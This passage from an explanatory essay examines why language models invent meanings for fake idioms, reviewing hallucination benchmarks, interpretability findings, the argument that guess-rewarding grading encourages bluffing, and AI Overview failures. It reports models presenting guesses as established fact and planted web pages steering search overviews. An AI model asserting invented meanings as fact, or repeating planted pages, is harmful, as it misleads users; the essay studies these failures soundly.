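Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, came closer to the badger problem by testing models on idioms and proverbs. They worked in Persian, and one part of their benchmark consists of 200 fake sayings of four kinds:

- **Changed word.** A real proverb says that the moon won't stay behind the clouds. In the fake version, it is the sun.
- **Reversed meaning.** "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" becomes "a foolish friend is better than a wise enemy".
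- **Copied structure.** A new sentence has the rhythm or contrast of a proverb but no connection to a real one.
- **False cultural reference.** A new saying mentions familiar customs, characters or stories from Persian culture in an invented setting.

People wrote the first two kinds, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the others. Native speakers then checked that none of the 200 appeared in dictionaries or natural use.

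Models were generally better at rejecting sayings with a changed word or a false cultural reference than those with a reversed meaning or a copied structure. Someone searching for a half-remembered proverb might get a word wrong. If the same pattern holds in English, sayings like the badger one, which resemble those with a copied structure, are among the harder cases.

Hosseini and colleagues asked six models two questions about each saying, "Is this fake?" and "Is this real?" They counted a hallucination whenever a model accepted the fake saying as genuine. The last column gives the share of sayings on which the model reached the same verdict both times. All figures are percentages.

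| Model | Average | Accepted when asked "fake?" | Accepted when asked "real?" | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.50 | 21.50 | 7.50 | 86.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.75 | 37.00 | 4.50 | 65.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.00 | 39.50 | 2.50 | 61.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.25 | 63.00 | 3.50 | 38.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.75 | 78.50 | 45.00 | 63.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.25 | 94.50 | 72.00 | 75.50 |

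Every model did much better on "Is this real?" than on the other question, although both require the same judgement. A model that could recognise a fake saying should do equally well on both, so the models probably tended to give one answer regardless of the saying.

A model can average 50% across the two questions with no knowledge of proverbs, by always giving the same answer. All 200 sayings are fake, so a model that always says yes would be 100% accurate on "Is this fake?" and 0% accurate on "Is this real?" A model that always says no would get the opposite scores. Either model would contradict itself on every saying, calling it fake in response to one question and real in response to the other.

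DeepSeek-V3 came close to the model that always says no. Its rates imply that it denied both that the saying was fake and that it was real for 121 of the 200 sayings. Its low rate of 3.50% on "Is this real?" is therefore mostly unrelated to recognising fakes.

The direction of this habit is somewhat uncertain because Hosseini and colleagues describe the two questions inconsistently. In the main text, the "fake-detection" prompt asks whether the saying is fake, but in the appendix it asks whether the saying is real, with "no" as the correct answer. If the appendix is right, the headings of the two "accepted" columns should be swapped, and the models lean towards yes. That would reverse any practical advice about which question to ask. The averages and the shares of matching verdicts are the same either way.

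Those averages are therefore the better guide. GPT-4.1 accepted 14.50% of the fakes and usually gave the same verdict under both questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3 scored below the 50% that a model would get by always answering yes or always answering no. Gemma's rates imply that it accepted 142 of the 200 sayings as genuine under both questions, so a bias towards yes or no cannot explain its failure.

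Even a low average could be misleading. This part of the benchmark contains no real sayings, so a model that called every saying fake would get full marks. Hosseini and colleagues also never asked the models to explain the fake sayings. Given how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved in PhantomBench, a model might reject a saying when asked whether it is real and still explain it when asked what it means.

In another part of the benchmark, Hosseini and colleagues reversed the task, giving the models 200 meanings and asking for a Persian saying that expressed each one. With meanings written by people, GPT-4.1 produced something that was not a real saying 20.5% of the time. Qwen3-235B did so 69.5% of the time, although it was second best at rejecting fake sayings. When Qwen3-235B had to translate English idioms into Persian ones, 94% of its answers were literal translations or inventions.

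OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have all released successors to the models tested. Models also generally have less text to learn from in Persian than in English, so the same models might have done better on English sayings.

### Nonsense in professional language

BullshitBench includes many of those successors. Its creator, Peter Gostev, publishes the questions, code and results in a repository, *BullshitBench v2*, under the username petergpt. The current version has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use 13 techniques, such as referring to a plausible framework that does not exist or applying a real mechanism where it makes no sense. One legal question concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of part of a board resolution, although nobody measures the intensity of a board's fiduciary duties.

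Three language models grade each response, and the final score is the average of their grades. A response gets 2 points for rejecting the broken premise ("clear pushback"), 1 for raising problems but still engaging with the premise ("partial challenge"), and 0 for treating the question as valid ("accepted nonsense").

Arena, a company that compares AI models, has published results for 88 configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings. Clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. These were the best results from several developers:

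| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |

Other models did far worse. DeepSeek V3.2 managed 13% and Mistral Large 2%.

Models have improved unevenly at challenging nonsense prompts. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time. Anthropic's models then improved quickly. Arena's figures show that Claude Opus 4.1 challenged 43% of nonsense prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 challenged 91%. OpenAI's rate rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's reached 48% with Gemini 3 Pro but fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

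By 7 May 2026, the results covered 156 configurations, and petergpt had just added the chat version of GPT-5.5. That model clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partially challenged 39 and accepted 27. On an earlier set of 55 questions about general subjects, it pushed back on only 8 and accepted 27. Professional jargon is therefore not the only reason models accept nonsense, and everyday subjects are closer to what most people search for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so even these scores describe an earlier generation.

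### Does BullshitBench reward bluntness?

An independent critique, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the benchmark confuses detecting nonsense with refusing to engage with it. Judges are told to give 0 points to a response that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. A model that detects the nonsense but still tries to help can therefore score the same as one that misses it.

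Gemini 2.0 Flash did this with the question about fiduciary intensity. It called the phrase "not a standard legal term, but we can define it", then built a scoring system around its definition. All three judges scored the answer 0.

Ashita Orbis searched 3,242 lowest-graded responses for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or about 6%. Adding words like "metaphor" and "analogy" raised the share to 25%, but those words were more common in failed responses than in successful ones, so they are poor evidence that a model detected a problem. The 6% is approximate because it comes from matching word patterns, not from people reading the responses.

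Counting those 6% as partial challenges would raise Anthropic's average only from 1.352 to 1.364 out of 2, and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782. The objection is right about what the benchmark measures, but it does not explain the large gap between the two companies' models.

The strict grading also has a good defence, which Ashita Orbis acknowledges. If a model detects that a medical concept is fake but still gives the user a treatment plan based on it, the user, who sees only the response, is no safer than if the model had detected nothing.

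The criticism is stronger on reasoning. Arena found that extra reasoning often made models worse at rejecting nonsense, and suggested that training teaches them to solve whatever problem they receive. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of the same model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning helped in 8 pairs, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Outside the Claude family, it also tended to make responses longer. The judges must consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, so a long response can lose points because the warning takes up less of it.

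But length is not always the cause. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected one nonsense legal question and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent", offered to build an answer from several theories, and scored 0. Ashita Orbis considers the second answer a sign of deeper understanding that the grading did not capture. But a user who read that answer would be more convinced that the question made sense, so the 0 seems fair.

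The judges add further uncertainty. They were not unanimous on 30% of the responses, and a standard measure of their agreement was 0.664, just under the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models an average of 0.261 points higher than the other two judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other judges did, so favouritism by the Claude judge does not explain Anthropic's lead.

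PhantomBench and BullshitBench can also score the same kind of response differently. Suppose a model replies that it knows of no saying about licking a badger twice, but that the words might mean you can't fool someone a second time. Jung and Gonen would count this as an abstention. Under BullshitBench's rules, it would probably be a partial challenge, and it could score 0 if the judges thought the guess outweighed the warning.

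## Why does a model explain a phrase that has no meaning?

Google's explanation of "you can't lick a badger twice" combined a reasonable guess at the phrase's meaning with the false claim that it was an idiom. Both the guess and the false claim need explaining. Researchers have looked for the cause in the wording of questions, in signals inside the model, and in how developers train and grade models. None of the research described here used the made-up sayings of April 2025, so applying it to the badger phrase takes some inference.

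### Skill at interpreting new phrases

People often understand combinations of words they have never heard. Someone who hears "stew skillet" for the first time will probably think of a skillet for cooking stew. In 2019, the linguist Beth Levin and colleagues asked people to explain 38 such new compounds and found that their explanations were highly consistent. For man-made things, such as a stew skillet, people tended to mention how the object is made or used. For natural things, such as "swamp squash", they tended to mention an essential property, like where it grows.

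Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, gave the same task to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They labelled each explanation by the relation it gave between the two words, such as purpose, material or location. In the best setting, the mix of relations in GPT-3's answers correlated at 0.93 with the mix in people's answers. Li and colleagues also wrote new compounds, in case the original ones had been in GPT-3's training data, and GPT-3 did about as well on those.

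Li and colleagues then replaced the ordinary words with nonsense. In one version, the prompt defined "gmtomflxri" as a tropical yellow fruit and "putrlv" as a piece of furniture, then asked what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" was. The correlation with people's original answers fell to 0.105. Many answers were unusable, and about 30% of those reversed the two parts, like defining a banana table as a banana. They concluded that GPT-3 may have relied on what it had learned about particular words rather than a general understanding of how compounds work.

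GPT-3 is long out of date, but the result helps to explain why models so easily invent meanings for made-up sayings. "Lick", "badger" and "twice" are ordinary words that appear many times in a model's training data.

No one has published a trace of how Google's model reached its explanation, but the phrase itself contains nearly everything the model needed. "You can't" followed by a verb and an animal is a familiar pattern for a proverb, as in "you can't teach an old dog new tricks". The pattern suggests a general lesson, so the badger probably stands for a person. "Lick" is an informal word for "defeat", and "twice" implies that somebody has already licked the badger. Together, these clues give "you can't defeat the same opponent a second time". The overview used "trick or deceive" instead of "defeat", perhaps because "fool me once, shame on you" is a much better-known saying about what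 happens the second time.

Each of these steps uses knowledge of the separate words or of similar proverbs, and none requires a record of anyone using the phrase. A person could reason the same way and say, "I've never heard that, but it might mean you can't fool someone twice." The overview gave much the same guess but presented it as a definition.

GPT-3's guesses in the compound experiments weren't misleading because the prompt asked for a guess. One version asked, "What would you think this refers to?" "A skillet for stew" is a good answer to that question, but the same answer to the search "stew skillet meaning" could suggest that cooks use the term.

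Models can invent meanings because they are good at interpreting phrases, but that skill doesn't explain why some models do it far more than others. Any model tested in PhantomBench could probably put together a meaning for "levamisole dermatitis", yet the share of fake terms that a model explained ranged from 8% to 87%. The skill also doesn't explain invented facts that nobody could work out from the words, such as the peanut butter experiment that supposedly gave rise to "peanut butter platform heels".

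### Questions that assume the phrase exists

If a colleague says, "My sister's train is late," you normally accept that the colleague has a sister without asking for proof. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation in his 1979 paper *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. When a remark makes sense only if some assumption holds, listeners usually start treating it as shared, within limits, even if nobody had mentioned it.

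A model that supplies a meaning for the badger saying behaves like the polite listener. But the listener has a good reason to accept that the speaker has a sister, because people generally know whether they have one. Someone who looks up a saying often doesn't know whether it is real, and may be searching to find out, so the query is poor evidence that the saying exists.

People mostly ask what something means when they have come across it somewhere, so in the text that models learn from, an explanation probably follows such a question far more often than a denial that the thing exists. A language model that continues this pattern will explain the badger phrase, even without any sense of politeness.

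The best evidence that wording matters comes from Jung and Gonen, who found that most models accept far fewer fake terms when asked whether the terms exist than when asked what they mean. Other kinds of false assumption also cause trouble. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, several of which contain false premises. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall, had persistent difficulty with the false-premise questions and often gave a definite answer without pointing out the error.

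Accommodation can't be the whole cause. A question about a term's date also takes the term for granted, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely gave a date for a fake term.

Jung and Gonen's suggestion that dates leave less room for plausible answers doesn't fit every model either. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B answered 55.01% of the questions about dates, about the same share as for meaning, and 72.68% of those about places. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 0.94% and 3.58%, respectively. Whatever usually keeps Llama from inventing a place of origin is missing or much weaker in GPT-OSS. The wording of a question can lead a model to invent an answer, but the result also depends on the model.

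### Internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

One possible explanation involves a signal inside the model that tracks whether it has any facts to recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such signals in two of Google's small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and later found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers began with the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model for facts about each. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. The method is rough, since a model can guess a fact correctly about somebody it has no information on.

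They then examined the model's internal numbers at the last piece of each name. A model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers. These lists are hard to interpret directly, so Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break each list down into many simpler signals, only a few of them active at a time. For each signal, they calculated the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. A signal active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

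Some signals responded almost exclusively to known names, and others to unknown ones. The best signals did so for all four types of name and appeared in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" signal responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the top "unknown" signal responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these signals affect what the model writes, Ferrando and colleagues changed the signals' strength in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they altered the model so it could not produce that signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it changed some answers. For example, the unaltered model declined a question about a made-up player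 called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the signal was stronger. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

They also found part of the mechanism. To answer a question about a player, later layers must attend to the name and extract the relevant facts. The "unknown" signal reduces this attention, while the "known" signal increases it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, appears to have a related mechanism that makes it decline by default. Signals for familiar names suppress this default, so the model answers. This can go wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is unavailable. In one case, a real researcher's name seems to have been enough to make the model answer a question about his papers, and the answer was wrong.

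### Could familiar words make a fake saying pass as known?

These findings may explain why a model would interpret the badger saying. Every word in it is common, and it is structured like a proverb. Perhaps these familiar parts produce a strong enough signal of familiarity to keep the model from declining, even though the whole phrase is new. This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues studied names, not sayings.

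Their own examples count against the idea that familiar words are enough to make a model treat a phrase as known. "Turquoise Submarine" consists of ordinary words and resembles the Beatles title "Yellow Submarine", but Gemma 2 2B registered it as unknown. The same happened with "20 Angry Men", which differs from the film title "12 Angry Men" only in the number. Two examples can't rule the idea out, and the model may be better at spotting a wrong film title than a wrong proverb.

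A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gives some informal evidence that features of one name can carry over to another. Adding signals specific to Michael Jordan to the fictional name "Michael Batkin" raised the probability of "basketball" as the next word from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. The experimenter added these signals by hand, so the post doesn't establish that sharing the first name "Michael" would have the same effect.

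It is also possible that the check for known names plays little part when a model explains a saying. A model has to recall a stored fact to give a basketball player's birthplace, and without one it has nothing sensible to work from. But it could build an explanation of a saying from the individual words, without recalling anything about the phrase as a whole. If so, even a perfectly accurate "unknown" signal might not stop it, unless training had linked that signal to saying that a phrase is unfamiliar.

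Such a link seems to develop in later training, at least for names. Ferrando and colleagues found their signals in the basic version of Gemma 2, before Google trained it to chat, and the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version. They think the later training used a mechanism that already existed. Google says it included examples that encouraged refusals when it trained Gemma 2, and that this improved the model's factual accuracy.

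### Why text without errors can still produce false statements

Models first learn from a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every document were accurate, so models repeating mistakes and jokes from the text may not fully explain invented meanings.

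Their argument compares writing with a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given response is valid. Imagine a test in which half the responses are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. If the probability it gives to a response is above a set threshold, the response counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on this test must also write false statements:

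share of errors written ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes responses above the threshold and how often those responses occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that normal pretraining tends to make δ small.

For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term of the formula is therefore 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the responses in the test, then at least 20% − 0.5% − δ, or 19.5% − δ, of its responses about birthdays will be wrong.

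Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from a document that states it. For facts of this kind, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Whether a sentence is an established saying looks like the same kind of fact. Nothing in the wording shows that "a stitch in time saves nine" is a real saying and "a swan won't prevent a hurricane" is not. If anything, the second is easier to understand. A model can learn common sayings through repetition, but it has no rule for telling a rare saying from one that somebody just made up. This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models which decline to explain fake terms often decline to explain rare real ones too.

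The 20% figure doesn't apply to made-up sayings, though. The calculation for birthdays assumes that each question has one correct answer, which the model may or may not have learned. An invented saying has no correct meaning to learn, so we can't use the theorem to predict how often a model will make one up.

Whether a made-up interpretation counts as a hallucination also depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala had no notion of truth beyond the source documents. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. A guess about the badger would then count as a hallucination even if it were labelled as a guess, since no document contains it. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. That definition would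 include the claim that the phrase is an idiom but not the labelled guess.

Kalai and colleagues think a finished product can avoid making false statements. They note that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. For sayings, the database could be a dictionary of proverbs. Such a system would never explain the badger saying, but it would also reply "I don't know" to questions about slang missing from the dictionary.

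### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and answer questions well. This training should also teach it to admit when it doesn't recognise a phrase, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages such admissions.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing somebody's birthday correctly. Guessing earns it 0.05 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns 0. Because a wrong answer loses no points, guessing is the better strategy however small the chance of being right. Developers who use test scores to choose between two versions of a model will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses more.

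Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but judging by its grading guide, admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

Their remedy is to subtract points for mistakes and to tell the model how many. They start from a confidence threshold, t, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). If p is the chance that a guess is right, its expected score is:

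p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) "I don't know" still scores 0, so the best strategy depends on how likely the guess is to be right:

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
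|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 | "I don't know" |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Guess |

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring. They expect a few more hallucination tests to achieve little, because a model that admits uncertainty would still score worse on all the others. They also want the instructions for each question to state the threshold. Otherwise, a heavier penalty for wrong answers would favor more cautious models, and developers could keep arguing about which penalty was fair.

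The argument applies only indirectly to the badger phrase. A guess about a birthday might be right, but no answer can correctly give the established meaning of a saying that has none. On a test made up of fake sayings, a model would gain nothing by explaining them. It could earn a point by replying that the phrase is not an established saying, if the grader marked that as correct. The incentive to guess comes from tests in which nearly every question has an answer. A model that learns to guess at rare facts on those tests may then also guess at the meaning of a newly invented phrase.

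That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it only with mathematics and a survey of how benchmarks award points. They did not train similar models under different scoring rules to see whether the penalty led to fewer inventions. The incentive is also much the same across the industry, so it can't by itself explain the large differences between models. Gemma 2 9B explained 27.64% of the fake terms in PhantomBench, and its successor, Gemma 3 12B, explained 87.26%. Google developed both while right-or-wrong tests were the norm. It also used refusal examples for Gemma 2, which shows that developers don't simply train for the highest score on such tests.

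Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats every error as equally bad and counts an answer as wrong if it contains a single falsehood. By that standard, the overview that gave sound advice about bathing rabbits was as wrong as the one about peanut butter and diamonds. They also acknowledge that the framework leaves out errors that depend on what the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The framework would also leave out an answer about the planet Mercury given to someone with a broken thermometer.

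### What later training changes

AbstentionBench gives more direct evidence about training because it tests models from before and after particular training stages. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out essential information. For example, one asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which determines the dose. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, which includes expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is wrong with the question. A small language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

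Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model first learned from examples of good responses, then from comparisons showing which of two responses was better. Both stages generally made it abstain more often when it should. It abstained less after the next stage, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

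The same thing happened with models trained to reason at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models on which they were based. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made it up and gave a definite answer.

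This is roughly what the scoring argument predicts. Checkable tasks normally have a right answer, so training rewards a model for finding it and gives no reward for stopping without one. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning, then left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models' internal numbers differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, even when the response does not say that a problem is unsolvable. Ferrando and colleagues found a weaker signal of this kind in an early Gemma chat model. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the signal would identify the correct one about 73% of the time. In these cases, part of the failure is that the reply does not reflect the internal signal, so a model may invent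 a meaning even when it has some indication that it shouldn't.

Instructions can close some of that gap. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt describing when a model should abstain, and both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without many more unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem, but the improvement shows that the models could have abstained on some questions they had been answering.

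Later results on reasoning are mixed. In PhantomBench, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS invented more than most of the other models. Jung and Gonen did not compare either one with the same model before reasoning training, so the difference could have come from something else in how the developers built them.

Training a model to reason is different from letting it reason for longer. Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 write between 512 and 4,096 tokens of reasoning. With more tokens, it got more answers right, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. They got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. GPT-OSS invented less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, although it left many answers unfinished. Jung and Gonen suggest that extra reasoning may help a model retrieve what it has stored, which could offset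 some of the harm. On BullshitBench, more reasoning helped some models and hurt others. The evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention is stronger than the evidence that longer reasoning does, but the former comes mainly from two models that have since had many successors.

Another possible cause is that developers reward models for seeming helpful. People who compare two responses may prefer a fluent explanation to an admission that there is no record of the phrase, especially if they don't know the phrase is fake. Jung and Gonen cite earlier research by Brahman and colleagues as evidence that training for helpfulness makes models less likely to refuse questions they can't answer. In the Tülu results, however, learning from comparisons generally increased abstention. The effect probably depends on which comparisons developers include in training.

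Before reinforcement learning began, Tülu became much less likely to abstain on questions that left out necessary information. This happened after the first stage of training, when it learned from example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples contained few such questions. If such examples also contain few questions about made-up sayings, a model has little chance to learn the right reply to the badger search.

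## Does searching the web first prevent invented meanings?

A model working from memory can't reliably tell a rare saying from one that somebody just made up. A web search can help, because if no page contains "you can't lick a badger twice", the product has a good reason to tell the user so. Google made a stronger claim in its May 2024 post about AI Overviews. It wrote that they generally don't "hallucinate" as other language model products might, because they show only information that top web results back up.

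Jung and Gonen noticed that the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before answering, and that this often helps them abstain when asked about non-existent concepts, probably because the search finds no matches. They gave no figures for how often it helps.

They also named three settings where search would not be enough. A search for a rare term may bring up a few pages, but a model that learned little about the term in training may still get it wrong. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real concepts, so the model declines to explain them. Some organisations, such as those in health care or national security, may not be able to let a model search the web.

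AI Overviews already search the web, but one still made up a meaning for the badger saying. Retrieval can fail because the web has nothing reliable on the query, or because the pages it finds match only some of the words, are jokes, were planted, or report an earlier mistake.

### When the web has nothing reliable

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A search for "basketball" returns almost endless pages, and a search for a random string of letters returns none. The problem arises with searches between these extremes, which return some results but few good ones.

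One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated content from services such as AccuWeather and Yellowpages.com, which produce a page for every US town. Anyone who scans that list can see how little information it contains, but a model asked to describe the town would receive the same pages and might fill the gaps with whatever is typical of small Texas towns.

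The web has no pages about a saying that somebody invented this morning. An empty set of results would be useful evidence that the phrase is not established, but the model may never receive one.

### When pages match the words but not the phrase

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) compares semantic search with a web cache, which stores copies of pages and reports a miss when it doesn't have the one requested. Semantic search looks for passages similar in meaning to the query and always returns its best matches, even when none of them contains the answer.

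Google's query fan-out could have a similar effect because, according to PPC Land, it replaces the user's query with several related searches. Before people began posting about the badger saying, a search for its exact words would have found nothing, but searches for "badger idioms" or "sayings about being fooled twice" would have found many results. Google has not published the searches behind that overview, so this explanation is a guess.

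The two "black swan" articles linked beside Willison's invented saying about a swan and a hurricane look like this kind of failure. Such pages are hard to filter out by counting shared words. Chen and colleagues tried this on a standard set of reading questions, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word overlap scored 0.993 at separating questions a passage could answer from unrelated questions, but only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. A word-overlap filter would therefore remove pages on other subjects but might well keep the black swan articles.

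Searching for the exact phrase is a better check. Google already did this in Android Authority's tests, but its overview explained the phrase even though the results page showed no match below it. But a person who gets one word of a real proverb wrong will also find no exact match.

### When the page is a joke or a plant

Google's 2024 post explains how an overview came to answer the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had searched for this before screenshots of the overview spread, and few web pages discuss it seriously, so Google called it a data void. However, a geological software company had republished satire on the subject on its website, and the overview linked to that site.

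Retrieval had found a page about exactly the right question, but the system failed to recognise the page as a joke. Sarcastic forum posts led to other errors, such as the advice to put glue on pizza. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison (2024) called gullibility a fundamental trait of all large language models.

People can also publish false pages on purpose. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post about a fictional hot dog eating championship in South Dakota and put himself at the top of its rankings. A day later he searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Google put him first and cited his win.

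A Google spokesperson replied that most examples like this are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That may be true of the hot dog searches, but Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who create pages about an obscure term and then encourage people to search for it. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes people who surrounded new terms with material to attract curious people. A product that explained a phrase whenever it found a page explaining it would repeat whatever these manipulators had written.

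### When reports of a mistake look like evidence

In November 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that few people had searched for before. Golebiewski and boyd describe how manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the town, and then the gunman, with the left-wing Antifa movement. Newsweek soon published a headline blaming Antifa for the murders that ended with "According to Far-Right Media". Search engines cut off that ending, so people saw the accusation without its source. Vice and the fact-checking site Snopes then addressed the rumour, but Golebiewski and boyd argue that even headlines meant to deny a rumour can help spread it.

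The badger saying now has pages of this kind because journalists quoted Google's explanation word for word to make fun of it. A model that receives a whole article should be able to tell the user that the saying is a famous fake. If it receives only the sentence with the explanation, it has a published definition of the phrase and no sign that the article quoted the definition to mock it.

### Google's limits on nonsensical searches

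After AI Overviews suggested eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. It said it had built better ways to detect nonsensical queries that should not bring up an overview, and had limited the use of satire and humour as sources. It had also cut back on user-generated content that could offer misleading advice, and restricted overviews for types of query where they weren't helpful.

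Detecting nonsense was the right kind of measure for made-up sayings, because it can block an overview whatever pages the search returns. Yet in April 2025, eleven months later, Engadget and many others still got overviews for phrases they had invented. The detection may have worked better for absurd questions, like the one about eating rocks, than for phrases worded like ordinary proverbs. Schwartz's October 2026 report suggests that later improvements did not fully solve the problem either.

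So the limits had gaps, but their size is unclear because nobody outside Google knows how many nonsensical searches the filters stopped. The only rate in the post is for policy violations, which Google found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that brought up an overview. Those violations involve harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so an invented meaning for a harmless phrase would not normally count.

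### What models do with inadequate pages

Poor search results don't have to lead to a bad answer. A careful reader given two articles about black swans would notice that neither explained the saying. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models detect such gaps.

They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the query. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. If the query is ambiguous, the text must also make it possible to tell the readings apart and answer the intended one. For "What sport does Mia play?", the text would be sufficient if it said that a Mia from New York plays basketball and a Mia from California plays volleyball. By this standard, pages that cover only the planet would probably be insufficient for the query "mercury".

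The larger models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the retrieved text was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Insufficient search results can even lead to more wrong answers than no results. Chen and colleagues cite one comparison from the study in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no retrieved text to 66.1% with insufficient text.

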